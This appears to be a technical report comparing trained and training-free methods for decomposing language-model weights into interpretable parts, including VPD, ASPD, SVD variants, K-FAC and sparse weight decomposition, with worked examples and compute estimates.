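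| Adversarial search | Possibly more steps and a lower rate for deeper models | 3 steps at a rate of 0.01 for all three |
| Training text | 13 billion tokens in their own run | 2 billion tokens |

The first row is the clearest departure. VPD's own language model ended with 9,972 alive subcomponents across 24 matrices, so a single matrix of the same size is unlikely to need close to 24,576. The smaller importance network is easier to defend because it receives the input of one matrix instead of 24. The right importance coefficient depends on how strongly the matrix affects the output, so that choice is harder to judge, but using one value for three such different matrices suggests little tuning.

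Cao and colleagues tried to improve VPD's scores. With the L0 controller added, plain VPD scored 0.34 on GPT-2 and 0.20 on Qwen, no better than without it. Ignoring importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues do in their intruder tests, raised VPD's score on GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.53, about level with PD Transcoder. With that cut-off and the internal loss, VPD reached 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen. These scores are well below ASPD's but clearly above chance, and the Gemma score is higher than PD Transcoder's.

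A single attention output matrix in the middle of Qwen may matter very little to the final predictions, because the residual stream carries most information past it. If VPD decomposed only that matrix, it could then remove all of it with little increase in its reconstruction losses. ASPD divides its internal loss by the variance of the matrix's output, so its signal is equally strong whether or not later layers use that output. This is an advantage for describing what a matrix writes. But if the goal is to describe what the model uses, it might be correct to treat much of the matrix as unimportant, as VPD would. Removing the whole matrix and measuring how much the predictions change would show how much it matters, but Cao and colleagues don't report this test.

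The models are much larger than the one VPD decomposed, but each decomposed matrix has fewer weights than the 28 million that VPD decomposed together: 2.4 million in GPT-2's up matrix, about 17 million in Qwen's output matrix and about 21 million in Gemma's down matrix. The comparison shows that VPD does badly on these matrices with these settings, but not how a tuned VPD would do on them or on all the matrices of a larger model.

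### ASPD's own robustness

Cao and colleagues don't test ASPD under stochastic or adversarial masks, or report how much a model's predictions change when the active subcomponents replace a matrix. So we don't yet know whether ASPD meets the condition that VPD only partly meets on its own model.

The nearest evidence comes from adding VPD's losses to PD Transcoder. Training the parts to sum to the weights lowered the intruder score from 0.54 to 0.45 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.36 on Qwen. Adding random ablations instead lowered it to 0.18 and 0.22, roughly chance. In VPD with the internal loss, removing the ablation losses lowered the intruder score on GPT-2 and raised it slightly on the two larger models, but made edits less localised on all three. Given these mixed results, Cao and colleagues left these losses out of ASPD without trying them there.

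The PD Transcoder result may mean that its parts are readable only because they never have to work while other parts are switched off. That would be the kind of feature splitting that ablation robustness discourages. But this was a poor test of the ablation losses, because Cao and colleagues added them one at a time. With random ablations alone, nothing ensures that turning every part on gives back the original matrix, as it does in VPD. They also could not add adversarial masks without changing the architecture. They still think ablation losses could make parts easier to edit independently, and leave adapting the losses to ASPD for later work.

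### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

In their largest run, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small together, with 6,144 subcomponents each (442,368 in total). With 32 active per matrix, each token uses about 2,304 subcomponents, compared with 205 for VPD's smaller model.

They used this decomposition to study a GPT-2 circuit that other researchers had mapped in 2022. The circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, "S-inhibition" heads use this to steer later heads away from "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name. The earlier work had identified the heads but not the parts of their weights that perform these steps.

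Cao and colleagues searched the known heads for the subcomponents that contributed most to each head's behaviour. In a layer 3 head, they found an output subcomponent that responds to repeated names. In a layer 5 head, a query subcomponent that responds to names matches a key subcomponent that responds to the token after a name. Output subcomponents from both heads feed into a layer 8 head, which attends from the final "to" to the second "John". Deleting one query and one key subcomponent from that head's matrices largely removed this attention.

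They also tested some of these roles on artificial text. On sequences of random tokens followed by the same tokens in a new order, the repeated-name subcomponent in layer 3 had the highest duplicate-token score of any subcomponent that read mainly from that head. This makes it unlikely that its role is specific to one sentence.

The deletions are good evidence that the subcomponents produce these attention patterns on this prompt. But Cao and colleagues measured the change in attention and did not report whether the model still answered "Mary" or what happened on other text. They also knew from earlier work which heads and positions to examine, so this tests whether ASPD can fill in a known circuit, which is easier than finding a new one. Some subcomponents were too general. They found none specific to "Mary" and several that all seemed to represent "token after a name", though only a few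 of these mattered. They suggest feature splitting as one possible reason.

### Learning from gradients

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) had earlier used a signal that is local in another sense. Its method, L3D, measures how the final output responds to tiny changes in the weights. For each input, it takes the output for another random input as a reference and computes the gradient of the distance between the two outputs with respect to the weights. It then learns a set of low-rank directions in weight space, so that a few of them are enough to reconstruct each gradient.

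The earlier matrix with rows $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ shows what these gradients contain. On the input $(1,0)$ the output is $(3,1)$. If the reference is $(1,3)$, the output for $(0,1)$, the gradient of the squared distance is

$$2\begin{pmatrix}3-1\\1-3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\-4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the first column of the gradient is non-zero, so the gradient identifies the weights that matter for this input. But that column points along $(1,-1)$, while the weights in the same column are $(3,1)$. L3D's directions describe how to change the output, and they don't have to add up to the weights.

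In a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, L3D found one direction per feature, as expected, with a gradient reconstruction error of 19%. Moving the weights far enough along one direction turned off that feature with little effect on the others. In a deeper toy network that squares each of five inputs, L3D also found the expected one direction per input, but the error was 32%. Chrisman and colleagues think they may have allowed too few active directions in that case.

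They also tried L3D with 100 directions on one attention block of an eight-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. The error was 40%, though many directions had a recognisable theme, such as predicting "you" after "Thank". On a block of a small image model, the error was 23%, but 40% of the directions were never used. These trials used little compute or tuning, and Chrisman and colleagues did not test edits on either model. Like APD, L3D relies on the effects of small changes to predict the effects of large ones.

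### Decomposing only what a task uses

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) kept VPD's final-output signal but reduced how much of the model the subcomponents must account for. Their method learns subcomponents only for a chosen set of target inputs and leaves everything else in the remainder.

Training alternates between target text and ordinary text. On target text, an adversary can turn off the remainder, so the subcomponents have to produce the output without it. On ordinary text, the remainder is always on, but the importance penalty still applies, which discourages subcomponents from responding where they aren't needed. Without the ordinary text, a subcomponent could respond in any way to directions that the target inputs never use, and removing it would have unpredictable effects on other text.

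In the 67-million-parameter model, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted CSS, the language that styles web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents with about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. A model made from these alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but broke down on other languages, where the divergence was at least 2. They report an adversarial KL of 0.45 and say this matches or beats the full decomposition. However, CSS is much narrower than general text, and the score depends on the length of the search.

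They then targeted two prompts in a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, about the size of GPT-2 small. The prompts were "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". The decomposition found 248 subcomponents. Deleting those specific to one prompt removed its completion and barely changed the predictions on other text, with a KL divergence below 0.01. When they trained on the two prompts alone, without ordinary text or the remainder, deleting any subcomponent had heavy side effects.

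In a harder test, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the write vectors of two pairs of subcomponents, rescaling them to fit. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including within ordinary code, while most other predictions hardly changed. Training had not prepared the subcomponents for new write vectors, so the swap is stronger evidence than deletion that they carry the association. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried the swap only on these two pairs and acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

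Final-output training, which has been claimed to fail in deeper models, worked here at 12 layers, at least for a very narrow target. But with such a narrow target, mechanisms that always act together on it can merge. On the smaller model, the two import prompts gave 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same inputs.

A model may also have two mechanisms that do the same job, and training can keep one and leave the other in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for such backups by deleting each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from the small circuit. If the deletion hurts only the circuit, the full model probably has a backup. In the 12-layer model, they found no clear sign of backups for the import prompts but some sign of them for CSS, so deleting the CSS subcomponents might not remove all of the model's CSS capability.

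## Factorising weights without training

All the methods so far learn their parts by gradient descent. Linear algebra can also split a weight matrix directly, using the weights alone or together with statistics of the activations or gradients around them. Most of these factorisations are guaranteed to be exact or the best possible by some measure, a guarantee that SPD, VPD and ASPD lack. But the measure is a total over the weights or an average over data, so it doesn't cover what the model needs on any single input.

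### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix of rank $R$ as

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{R}\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top.$$

The read vectors $v_i$ are unit length and perpendicular to each other, and so are the write vectors $u_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are ordered from largest to smallest. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, keeping the first $r$ parts gives the rank-$r$ matrix with the smallest squared error in the weights, and that error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. In *CPSVD*, Xv, Gao and colleagues (2025) take this theorem as their starting point for compressing language models.

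The same procedure applies to most linear steps in a transformer. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses it on the combined value and output matrix of each attention head in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Each part pairs a direction the head reads from the residual stream with one it writes back. *Beyond Components* (2025) appends a constant to the input and the biases to the matrix, so that SVD covers the biases too.

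SVD fails when a network's mechanisms are not perpendicular. Suppose that mechanism A reads the first coordinate and writes $(4,-1)$, and mechanism B reads the second and writes $(2,2)$:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{A}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}}_{B}.$$

The two write vectors are about 59 degrees apart, so SVD can't return both. It returns

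$$W=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values of about 4.47 and 2.24. Each part contains a piece of A and a piece of B. On the input $(1,0)$, A produces the correct output alone, while B reads zero and can have any mask. The singular parts contribute $(4,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, so this input needs both of them, and so does $(0,1)$. Dropping the smaller part keeps 80% of the squared weights, and no other rank-one matrix comes closer to $W$. But the output for $(0,1)$ changes from $(2,2)$ to $(2,0)$.

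SVD also can't return more parts than the matrix's rank. The pentagon network stores five features with a rank-two matrix, so SVD gives two parts. Both singular values are about 1.58, and when singular values are equal, any rotation of the parts is equally valid. The write vectors can therefore be any two perpendicular directions, so they can't be used to locate the five corners. When singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the parts by a large angle.

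The order of the parts is also an unreliable guide to their importance. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared the singular values of matrices in three pretrained language models, BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, with the distribution that random matrix theory predicts for untrained weights. Departures from that distribution are a sign of learning, and they appeared among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. The singular vectors at both ends overlapped considerably with the main directions of the activations. Removing the small parts can therefore delete something the network has learned.

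### Reading singular vectors as tokens

Interest in singular vectors as units of explanation grew after a 2022 post by Beren Millidge and Sid Black. They applied SVD to the MLP matrices and the combined value and output matrices of GPT-2 models, then multiplied the singular vectors by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. Many vectors gave high scores to tokens with a common theme, such as fire or journalism, while vectors from random matrices showed no themes. GPT-3 labelled roughly 70–80% of the first 30 singular vectors of each MLP matrix with a theme, though Millidge and Black considered the labels noisy. Deleting the "fire" part of one head lowered the probability of "fire" more than deleting the head's other parts, but deleting a single part rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

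A list of tokens shows what a part would do if its output went straight to the final prediction. When the part is in an early layer, later layers transform its output first. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested how much this matters in Gemma-2-2B. They cut each matrix into blocks of input columns, applied SVD to each block, and added the resulting write vectors to the residual stream. They then measured the rank correlation between the actual change in token scores and the change predicted by the token list.

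For MLP down matrices, the correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers and 0.91 in the last. In the middle layers it ranged from about 0.14 to 0.54. At least for MLPs, token lists are therefore a good guide to a part's effect at the end of the network but almost useless near the start. Millidge and Black also found fewer interpretable vectors in early layers, but the vectors there may have roles that a token list can't show.

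Later work has tested singular parts by intervention. Using tasks such as indirect object identification (the "Mary and John" task), *Beyond Components* reports that single heads and MLPs contain several independent computations along different singular directions. Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, treat each singular part of an MLP matrix in GPT-2 as a detector paired with an effector. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* that the method scores each part by how strongly the input activates it and how much it supports a chosen token. A few high-scoring parts can recover the prediction of that token.

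This is useful for locating weights that promote a token. It is less useful as evidence of a mechanism, because parts chosen because they support a token are likely to produce it whether or not the full network depends on them. The six-subcomponent pronoun circuit had the same weakness. It also produced the right word, but failed when other parts were turned back on.

### Minimising output error instead of weight error

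Plain SVD treats an error in any input direction as equally bad, but a network's activations are much larger in some directions than in others. Compression researchers therefore minimise the average error in the matrix's output. Let $C=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ be the second-moment matrix of the inputs, which researchers estimate by running the network on sample text, and factor it as $C=SS^\top$. For an approximation $\hat W$,

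$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx-\hat Wx\|^2=\operatorname{tr}\big[(W-\hat W)\,C\,(W-\hat W)^\top\big]=\|WS-\hat WS\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The right-hand side is an ordinary squared weight error for the matrix $WS$, so the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem applies again. The best approximation comes from taking the SVD of $WS$, keeping the first $r$ parts, and multiplying the result by $S^{-1}$ on the right.

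In the example with mechanisms A and B, suppose 10% of inputs are $(1,0)$ and 90% are $(0,1)$. The two rank-one approximations then give the following outputs.

| Input | Share of inputs | Correct output | Plain SVD | Activation-weighted SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 10% | $(4,-1)$ | $(4,0)$ | $(1.97,\,1.56)$ |
| $(0,1)$ | 90% | $(2,2)$ | $(2,0)$ | $(2.20,\,1.75)$ |
| Mean squared error | | | 3.7 | 1.16 |

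Weighting cuts the average error by more than two thirds because it represents the common input well, but the error on the rare input is then 79% as long as the correct output.

In real models, the choice of which error to minimise makes a large difference. Xv and colleagues compressed LLaMA-7B with several methods and measured its perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss. The original model's perplexity is 5.68.

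| Method | Information used besides the weights | 20% compression | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | None | 20,061 | 52,489 | 105,474 |
| FWSVD | Approximate Fisher information, from gradients | 1,727 | 18,156 | 32,194 |
| ASVD | Activations | 11.14 | 1,407 | 57,057 |
| SVD-LLM | Activations, minimising output error | 7.89 | 13.85 | 72.94 |
| CPSVD | Activations, also keeping some columns whole | 7.20 | 10.85 | 38.61 |

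Plain SVD makes the model unusable at 20% compression, even though it has the smallest possible weight error for the rank it keeps. FWSVD usually needs retraining afterwards, as Xv and colleagues note, so its scores here understate what it can do. At 20% compression, SVD-LLM's perplexity rises by 39% on WikiText but more than doubles on C4, a collection of web pages. This is probably because the sample text used to compute its activation statistics was closer to WikiText.

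CPSVD does better because it treats the columns of a matrix differently. Xv and colleagues found that a few columns had far larger errors than the rest, so they stored those columns exactly and compressed the others. In the first layer, this reduced the error of the attention output matrix by more than 90%, but reduced the error of most of the other matrices by less than 10%.

Manvi and Tajreen also argue that SVD of a whole matrix summarises its output poorly. For each write vector, they measured the share of the output's squared length along it, minus the share along a random direction. In the MLP down matrix of layer 12, this difference averaged 0.122 for vectors from column blocks and 0.015 for vectors from the whole matrix.

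The comparison is unfair to the whole-matrix vectors. With the default settings, it uses 36 vectors of each kind. The whole-matrix vectors are perpendicular, so they divide the output's squared length between them, and their average share can't exceed $1/36$, or about 0.028. Vectors from different blocks can overlap, so the same part of the output can be counted many times. The whole-matrix vectors' average of 0.015 means that together they account for more than half of the output, which is a reasonable summary for a matrix with 2,304 output dimensions.

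### Bases from loss curvature

A small error at one matrix's output can still do great harm if later layers amplify it. To account for this, researchers use the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The Fisher information matrix gives an estimate of curvature, but for a weight matrix with $N$ entries it has $N^2$ of its own. K-FAC, which Mayner tried as a way to group learned subcomponents, approximates it with two much smaller matrices:

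$$F\approx G\otimes A,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

Here $a$ is the matrix's input, $g$ is the gradient of the loss at its output, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this approximation at Goodfire to split the weights. With $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ for the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $G$, and $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ for those of $A$, the split is

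$$W=\sum_{i,j}(u_i^\top Wv_j)\,u_iv_j^\top,$$

and the curvature along each part is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The sum is exact. Because every write vector pairs with every read vector, a 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million parts, though they share only 3,840 vectors. Merullo and colleagues needed about 20 million tokens of text to estimate $A$ and $G$, and no labels.

They used the split to separate memorised text from general abilities. For a single memorised passage, the loss curves sharply along some direction in the weights, but different passages have different sharp directions. If a direction has a curvature of 100 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest, its average curvature is 0.01, compared with 1 for a direction that has a curvature of 1 on every input. Memorisation should therefore depend mostly on parts with low average curvature.

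Merullo and colleagues deleted such parts from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and compared the result with that of deleting small singular values from one layer.

| Measure | Original | K-FAC edit | SVD edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Memorised historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

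On this model, SVD did about as well as K-FAC without using any data to split the weights. K-FAC did better on two other models. On a smaller OLMo-2 model, it left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for SVD. On an image classifier trained with some false labels, both edits removed nearly all the memorised labels, but K-FAC restored the correct label for 66.5% of those images and SVD for 58.9%. Neither edit was fully unsupervised, because the researchers used known memorised text to choose which layers to edit.

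The K-FAC edit also affected other tasks unevenly. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with the answer in the prompt, but only 74–86% on recalling facts from memory and 66–74% on arithmetic. On one word problem, it reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It could still recall most common facts, but its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

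The deleted parts mattered little on average, but some inputs depended heavily on them. These results are good evidence that the curvature basis sorts weights by how widely the network uses them. They don't show that any individual part is a mechanism, because the edit removed large bands of parts at once. Merullo and colleagues also caution that low-curvature directions may hold precise, sophisticated structure as well as memorised text.

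### Eigenvectors of bilinear layers

An MLP's nonlinear function sits between its two matrices, so factorising each matrix separately leaves out how they work together. A bilinear MLP avoids this by replacing the nonlinear function with multiplication. Each hidden entry is the product of two linear readings of the input, $(p_a^\top x)(q_a^\top x)$. If a chosen output direction weights these entries by $d_a$, the layer's output along that direction is

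$$\sum_a d_a\,(p_a^\top x)(q_a^\top x)=x^\top Qx,\qquad Q=\tfrac12\sum_a d_a\,(p_aq_a^\top+q_ap_a^\top).$$

$Q$ is symmetric, so it has orthonormal eigenvectors $e_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the output is exactly $\sum_i\lambda_i(e_i^\top x)^2$. This decomposition covers both matrices and the multiplication between them, and needs no data. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) argued for the approach, and Pearce and colleagues developed it in a second paper the same year.

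The parts are still perpendicular, which can cause trouble even in a tiny layer. Take a layer that computes the logical AND of two inputs as $x_1x_2$. Its eigendecomposition is

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2-\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2.$$

On the input $(1,1)$, the first part gives the correct answer, 1, and the second gives 0. On $(1,0)$, the parts give 0.25 and −0.25, which cancel. Removing either part then changes the output, even though the layer computes only one product, which is zero here. *Weight-based Decomposition* likewise notes that features from this kind of analysis do not necessarily activate sparsely.

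The method also needs a network with bilinear layers, which standard models such as GPT-2 don't have. The analysis itself requires no training, but to use it a researcher will usually have to train a new model first.

### Sparse read and write vectors

The vectors that SVD returns are dense, which means that nearly every part reads from and writes to almost every dimension. Yan and colleagues instead approximate a matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. In this report's notation, their method, sparse weight decomposition, solves

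$$\min_{U,V}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx-UV^\top x\|^2\quad\text{with at most } K \text{ non-zero entries in } U \text{ and } V \text{ together.}$$

Each column of $U$ and the matching column of $V$ form one rank-one part. In sparse weight decomposition, "sparse" refers to the entries of these vectors. In SPD and VPD, it refers to the number of parts each input needs, which sparse weight decomposition does not limit.

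Finding the best solution is computationally intractable, so the method, unlike SVD, is not guaranteed to find it. It alternates between the two factors, fixing one and fitting the other by regularised least squares, then setting the smallest entries to zero. Factorising a single matrix this way uses no gradient descent, so the method counts as training-free, although it iteratively fits the factors to sample activations.

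When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, the errors accumulated and the cross-entropy loss reached 3.90. They then lowered the loss to 3.44 by training the non-zero entries with gradient descent on 16.4 million tokens, which makes that version a trained method.

They also tried fitting the weights alone, by replacing the activation statistics with the identity matrix. With a quarter as many non-zero entries as the original matrix, this gave a relative weight error of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to activations. Here too, the version with the smaller weight error made worse predictions, as measured by cross-entropy loss.

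To test whether sparsity helps, Yan and colleagues compared their sparse parts with two exact splits of the same GPT-2 matrix, one from SVD and one from a random set of perpendicular write vectors. They ranked the parts in each split by their estimated effect on a task, kept the best ones, and fixed the rest at their average activations. The sparse parts needed fewer non-zero entries to preserve the same performance. This result partly follows from counting non-zero entries, since a dense part of that matrix has 3,840 of them and a sparse part has far fewer.

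Their closer inspections are promising but small. Of six highly ranked parts in a circuit for comparing numbers, four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. Deleting a single query part in one layer 9 attention head shifted attention sharply to the first token, with a KL divergence of 2.5 from the intact pattern. Another test used a part's read vector to make "down" a more likely completion of "The opposite of up is". The edit barely affected seven unrelated prompts, but it raised the score of "down" relative to "left" by only 0.216.

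Yan and colleagues found that parts of the MLP's first matrix often interact through the nonlinear function, and they warn against treating the parts as independent. They add that the parts may change with the sample text, the starting point and the number of zeros. Cao and colleagues say that SVD and sparse weight decomposition both have limited interpretability, but they test neither.

### Equal averages, different parts

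A low average error can't identify the parts that one input needs, because inputs with very different needs can have the same average statistics. The matrix from the first section shows this:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

One dataset contains the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in equal proportions. Another contains $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, also in equal proportions. The column split suits the first dataset and the sum-and-difference split suits the second, but both datasets have the same second-moment matrix $C$, which is half the identity.

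Plain SVD does not use the inputs, and activation-weighted SVD uses them only through $C$, so both return the sum-and-difference split for either dataset. Dropping the difference part gives a mean squared error of 2 out of a total squared output of 10 for both datasets, so the approximation is 80% accurate by this measure. However, the number of parts needed for each input differs between the datasets. In the first dataset, both inputs have an error of 2, while in the second, one input has no error and the other has an error of 4.

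The other methods have the same problem. K-FAC takes its read vectors from the same matrix $C$, and when $C$ is a multiple of the identity, any perpendicular pair is equally valid. Sparse weight decomposition also uses the data only through $C$, so its preference for zeros leads to the same factors for both datasets. A method can distinguish these datasets only if it uses information about individual inputs that $C$ doesn't contain, as SPD does by comparing the masked and original outputs for each input.

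## Cost and faithfulness of trained and training-free methods compared

The trained methods take more computation because they collect information about individual inputs. SPD and VPD run the network repeatedly with parts removed, while plain SVD never runs it. Researchers could test whether the extra computation is worthwhile by applying the same masks to learned subcomponents and singular parts at the same L0. In the closest published experiments, Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD and a transcoder, and Mayner compared ways of grouping subcomponents that VPD had already learned. None of the three used singular parts as an alternative to learned ones.

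The comparison would be a natural one, because Bushnaq and colleagues themselves describe VPD as similar to SVD.

### The nearest head-to-head results

Yan and colleagues compared VPD with sparse weight decomposition, their own training-free method. They replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small and in several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. For fairness, they compared circuits only between replacements whose cross-entropy losses differed by at most 0.001. They tested the highest-ranked parts for tasks such as choosing a pronoun, first by keeping only those parts and separately by removing only them.

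Sparse weight decomposition matched the trained methods' loss with less than 1% as much data. Its circuits also typically needed fewer connections and parts for the same task performance. A difference in data this large is unlikely to depend on details of the set-up.

The circuit result is weaker evidence about VPD. The original version of VPD did not reach the required loss, presumably when its unimportant subcomponents were turned off, since the subcomponents reproduce a matrix almost exactly when they are all on. Yan and colleagues therefore used a modified version that learns from the matrix's own output instead of the model's final predictions, so it lacks the training signal that VPD relies on for robustness. They also fixed the removed parts at their average activations, which tests only one setting of them.

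In *SVD and VPD*, the pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) applied both methods to a model with 13 billion parameters. SVD of the changes fine-tuning made to the MLP weights took 20 minutes on a CPU. The blogger ran VPD on ten MLP matrices with one H100, a data-centre GPU, but stopped after 11,800 of a planned 50,000 steps because of the cost. The blogger estimated that a decomposition good enough for a paper would need 200,000 steps.

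The two sets of results can't be compared directly. In layer 5, the main direction of the fine-tuning change in the down matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with a direction that the blogger had already linked to an "authority register". The post concludes that fine-tuning installed this direction through many components, because VPD used 93 subcomponents per token in the same layer. But those subcomponents belong to the MLP's gate matrix, and VPD decomposed the full weights instead of the change. Each matrix also had only 128 subcomponents, too few to sum to the weights of the down matrix, which can have a rank of up to 5,120.

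### What one training step involves

Bushnaq and colleagues' training details omit hardware and running time but are enough to estimate the amount of computation. Each VPD step processes 32,768 tokens. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token. A backward pass takes about twice as many, or about the same number as a forward pass if only the masks need gradients.

The masked network is larger than the original. Its subcomponents contain about 121 million numbers. It also needs the 28 million original weights to compute the remainders, and another 39 million to turn the final vector into token scores. The importance network has about 540 million parameters.

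| Part of a VPD step | Passes | Billions of operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | Forward | 0.13 |
| Importance network | Forward and backward | 3.2 |
| Random masks | Forward and backward | 1.1 |
| Two warm-up steps of the attack | Forward and backward, for the masks only | 1.5 |
| Final attack step | Forward and backward | 1.1 |
| Total | | About 7 |

The importance network accounts for almost half of the total, more than the whole adversarial search. Over 400,000 steps, VPD processes 13.1 billion tokens and uses about $9\times10^{19}$ operations. This is roughly four times as much arithmetic as training the original model, which took about $2\times10^{19}$ operations, counted the same way. An H100 that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 64 hours for the decomposition, and a real run would probably be slower because the masks take up so much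 memory.

SPD has no adversarial search, but its steps do not necessarily take less compute than VPD's. With 24 matrices, SPD's original losses would need 25 masked passes per step, while VPD needs four.

### The cost of a singular value decomposition

The number of operations for an SVD of an $m$ by $n$ matrix is roughly a constant times $mn\min(m,n)$. The constant depends on the algorithm, and ten is a reasonable value for a full decomposition. The 67-million-parameter model has 16 matrices of 768 by 768 and eight with sides of 768 and 3,072, so the total is

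$$10\,\big(16\times768^3+8\times768^2\times3072\big)\approx2\times10^{11}.$$

Running an input through an $m$ by $n$ matrix takes about $2mn$ operations, so computing the matrix's SVD takes as much arithmetic as running $5\min(m,n)$ tokens through it. For these matrices that is 3,840 tokens, fewer than eight full sequences. The number of tokens grows only in proportion to the matrix's smaller dimension. It would be 25,600 for the 13-billion-parameter model's down matrices, so SVD still takes little compute for much larger models.

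Other methods lie between the two extremes. The table gives rough estimates for the 67-million-parameter model. The K-FAC estimate assumes the same amount of text that Merullo and colleagues used on larger models, and the targeted estimate is 7% of VPD's total, the share that Vigouroux and Sharkey reported.

| Procedure | Text | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| SVD of all 24 matrices | None | $2\times10^{11}$ |
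| K-FAC split | 20 million tokens | $10^{16}$ |
| Targeted decomposition for CSS | CSS and ordinary text | $6\times10^{18}$ |
| Training the original model | 52 billion tokens | $2\times10^{19}$ |
| VPD | 13 billion tokens | $9\times10^{19}$ |

By these estimates, VPD takes about 400 million times as much arithmetic as SVD. If the estimate for VPD were ten times too high, the ratio would still be about 40 million. K-FAC is a more useful comparison for a researcher with a modest budget, because it uses data and gradients but needs only about 1/9,000 as much arithmetic as VPD.

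Training an interpretable model from scratch can take even more compute. According to a figure cited by Yan and colleagues, weight-sparse transformers take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and use as ordinary models of similar ability.

### How much a local signal saves

Cao and colleagues trained ASPD on all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small for 250,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 2 billion tokens in total. They used four GPUs but did not report the GPU type or the running time.

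ASPD used less than a sixth as much text as VPD but had far more parts. Its 442,368 read and write vector pairs contain about a billion numbers, over eight times as many as VPD's subcomponents contain. If the program computes all the pairs at every token, training takes at least $10^{19}$ operations. An implementation that skipped the inactive parts could take far fewer.

ASPD's saving in computation is clearest for a single matrix in a deep model. If the matrix is halfway through the network, ASPD needs only half a forward pass, because it uses only the activations around the matrix. VPD gets its training signal from the final predictions, so it needs one complete pass of the original network, followed by four masked passes through the second half. Each masked pass runs forward to the predictions and back again, with about the same amount of arithmetic in each direction, which brings VPD's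 total to the equivalent of about five complete forward passes. A VPD step therefore takes about ten times as much computation as an ASPD step, leaving out the networks that select the active parts.

### What singular parts guarantee

The singular parts of a matrix sum to it exactly, apart from rounding. VPD's subcomponents do so only with the remainder included, so SVD satisfies parameter faithfulness more simply. But SVD can return different parts for two networks that compute the same function. For example, multiplying one attention head's query weights by 10 and dividing its key weights by 10 leaves every attention score and prediction unchanged, but the leading singular parts of the layer's query matrix will then mostly reflect that head's weights. Rescaling VPD's write vectors in the same way would not affect its reconstruction losses.

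SVD also has no way to select parts for each input. Until a researcher adds one, every token uses all 768 parts of each full-rank matrix in this model. A simple rule is to keep the parts that contribute most to the output at each token. Because the write vectors are perpendicular, this is the best possible choice for the matrix's own output. If $S$ is the set of selected parts and the others have masks $m_i$, the squared error is

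$$\sum_{i\notin S}(1-m_i)^2\,\sigma_i^2\,(v_i^\top x)^2.$$

This error is largest when every unselected mask is 0, because perpendicular contributions can't cancel, unlike those of the three copying directions. An adversary therefore can't cause a larger error at the matrix's own output than the importance mask does. Independent random masks give one third of the importance mask's squared error on average.

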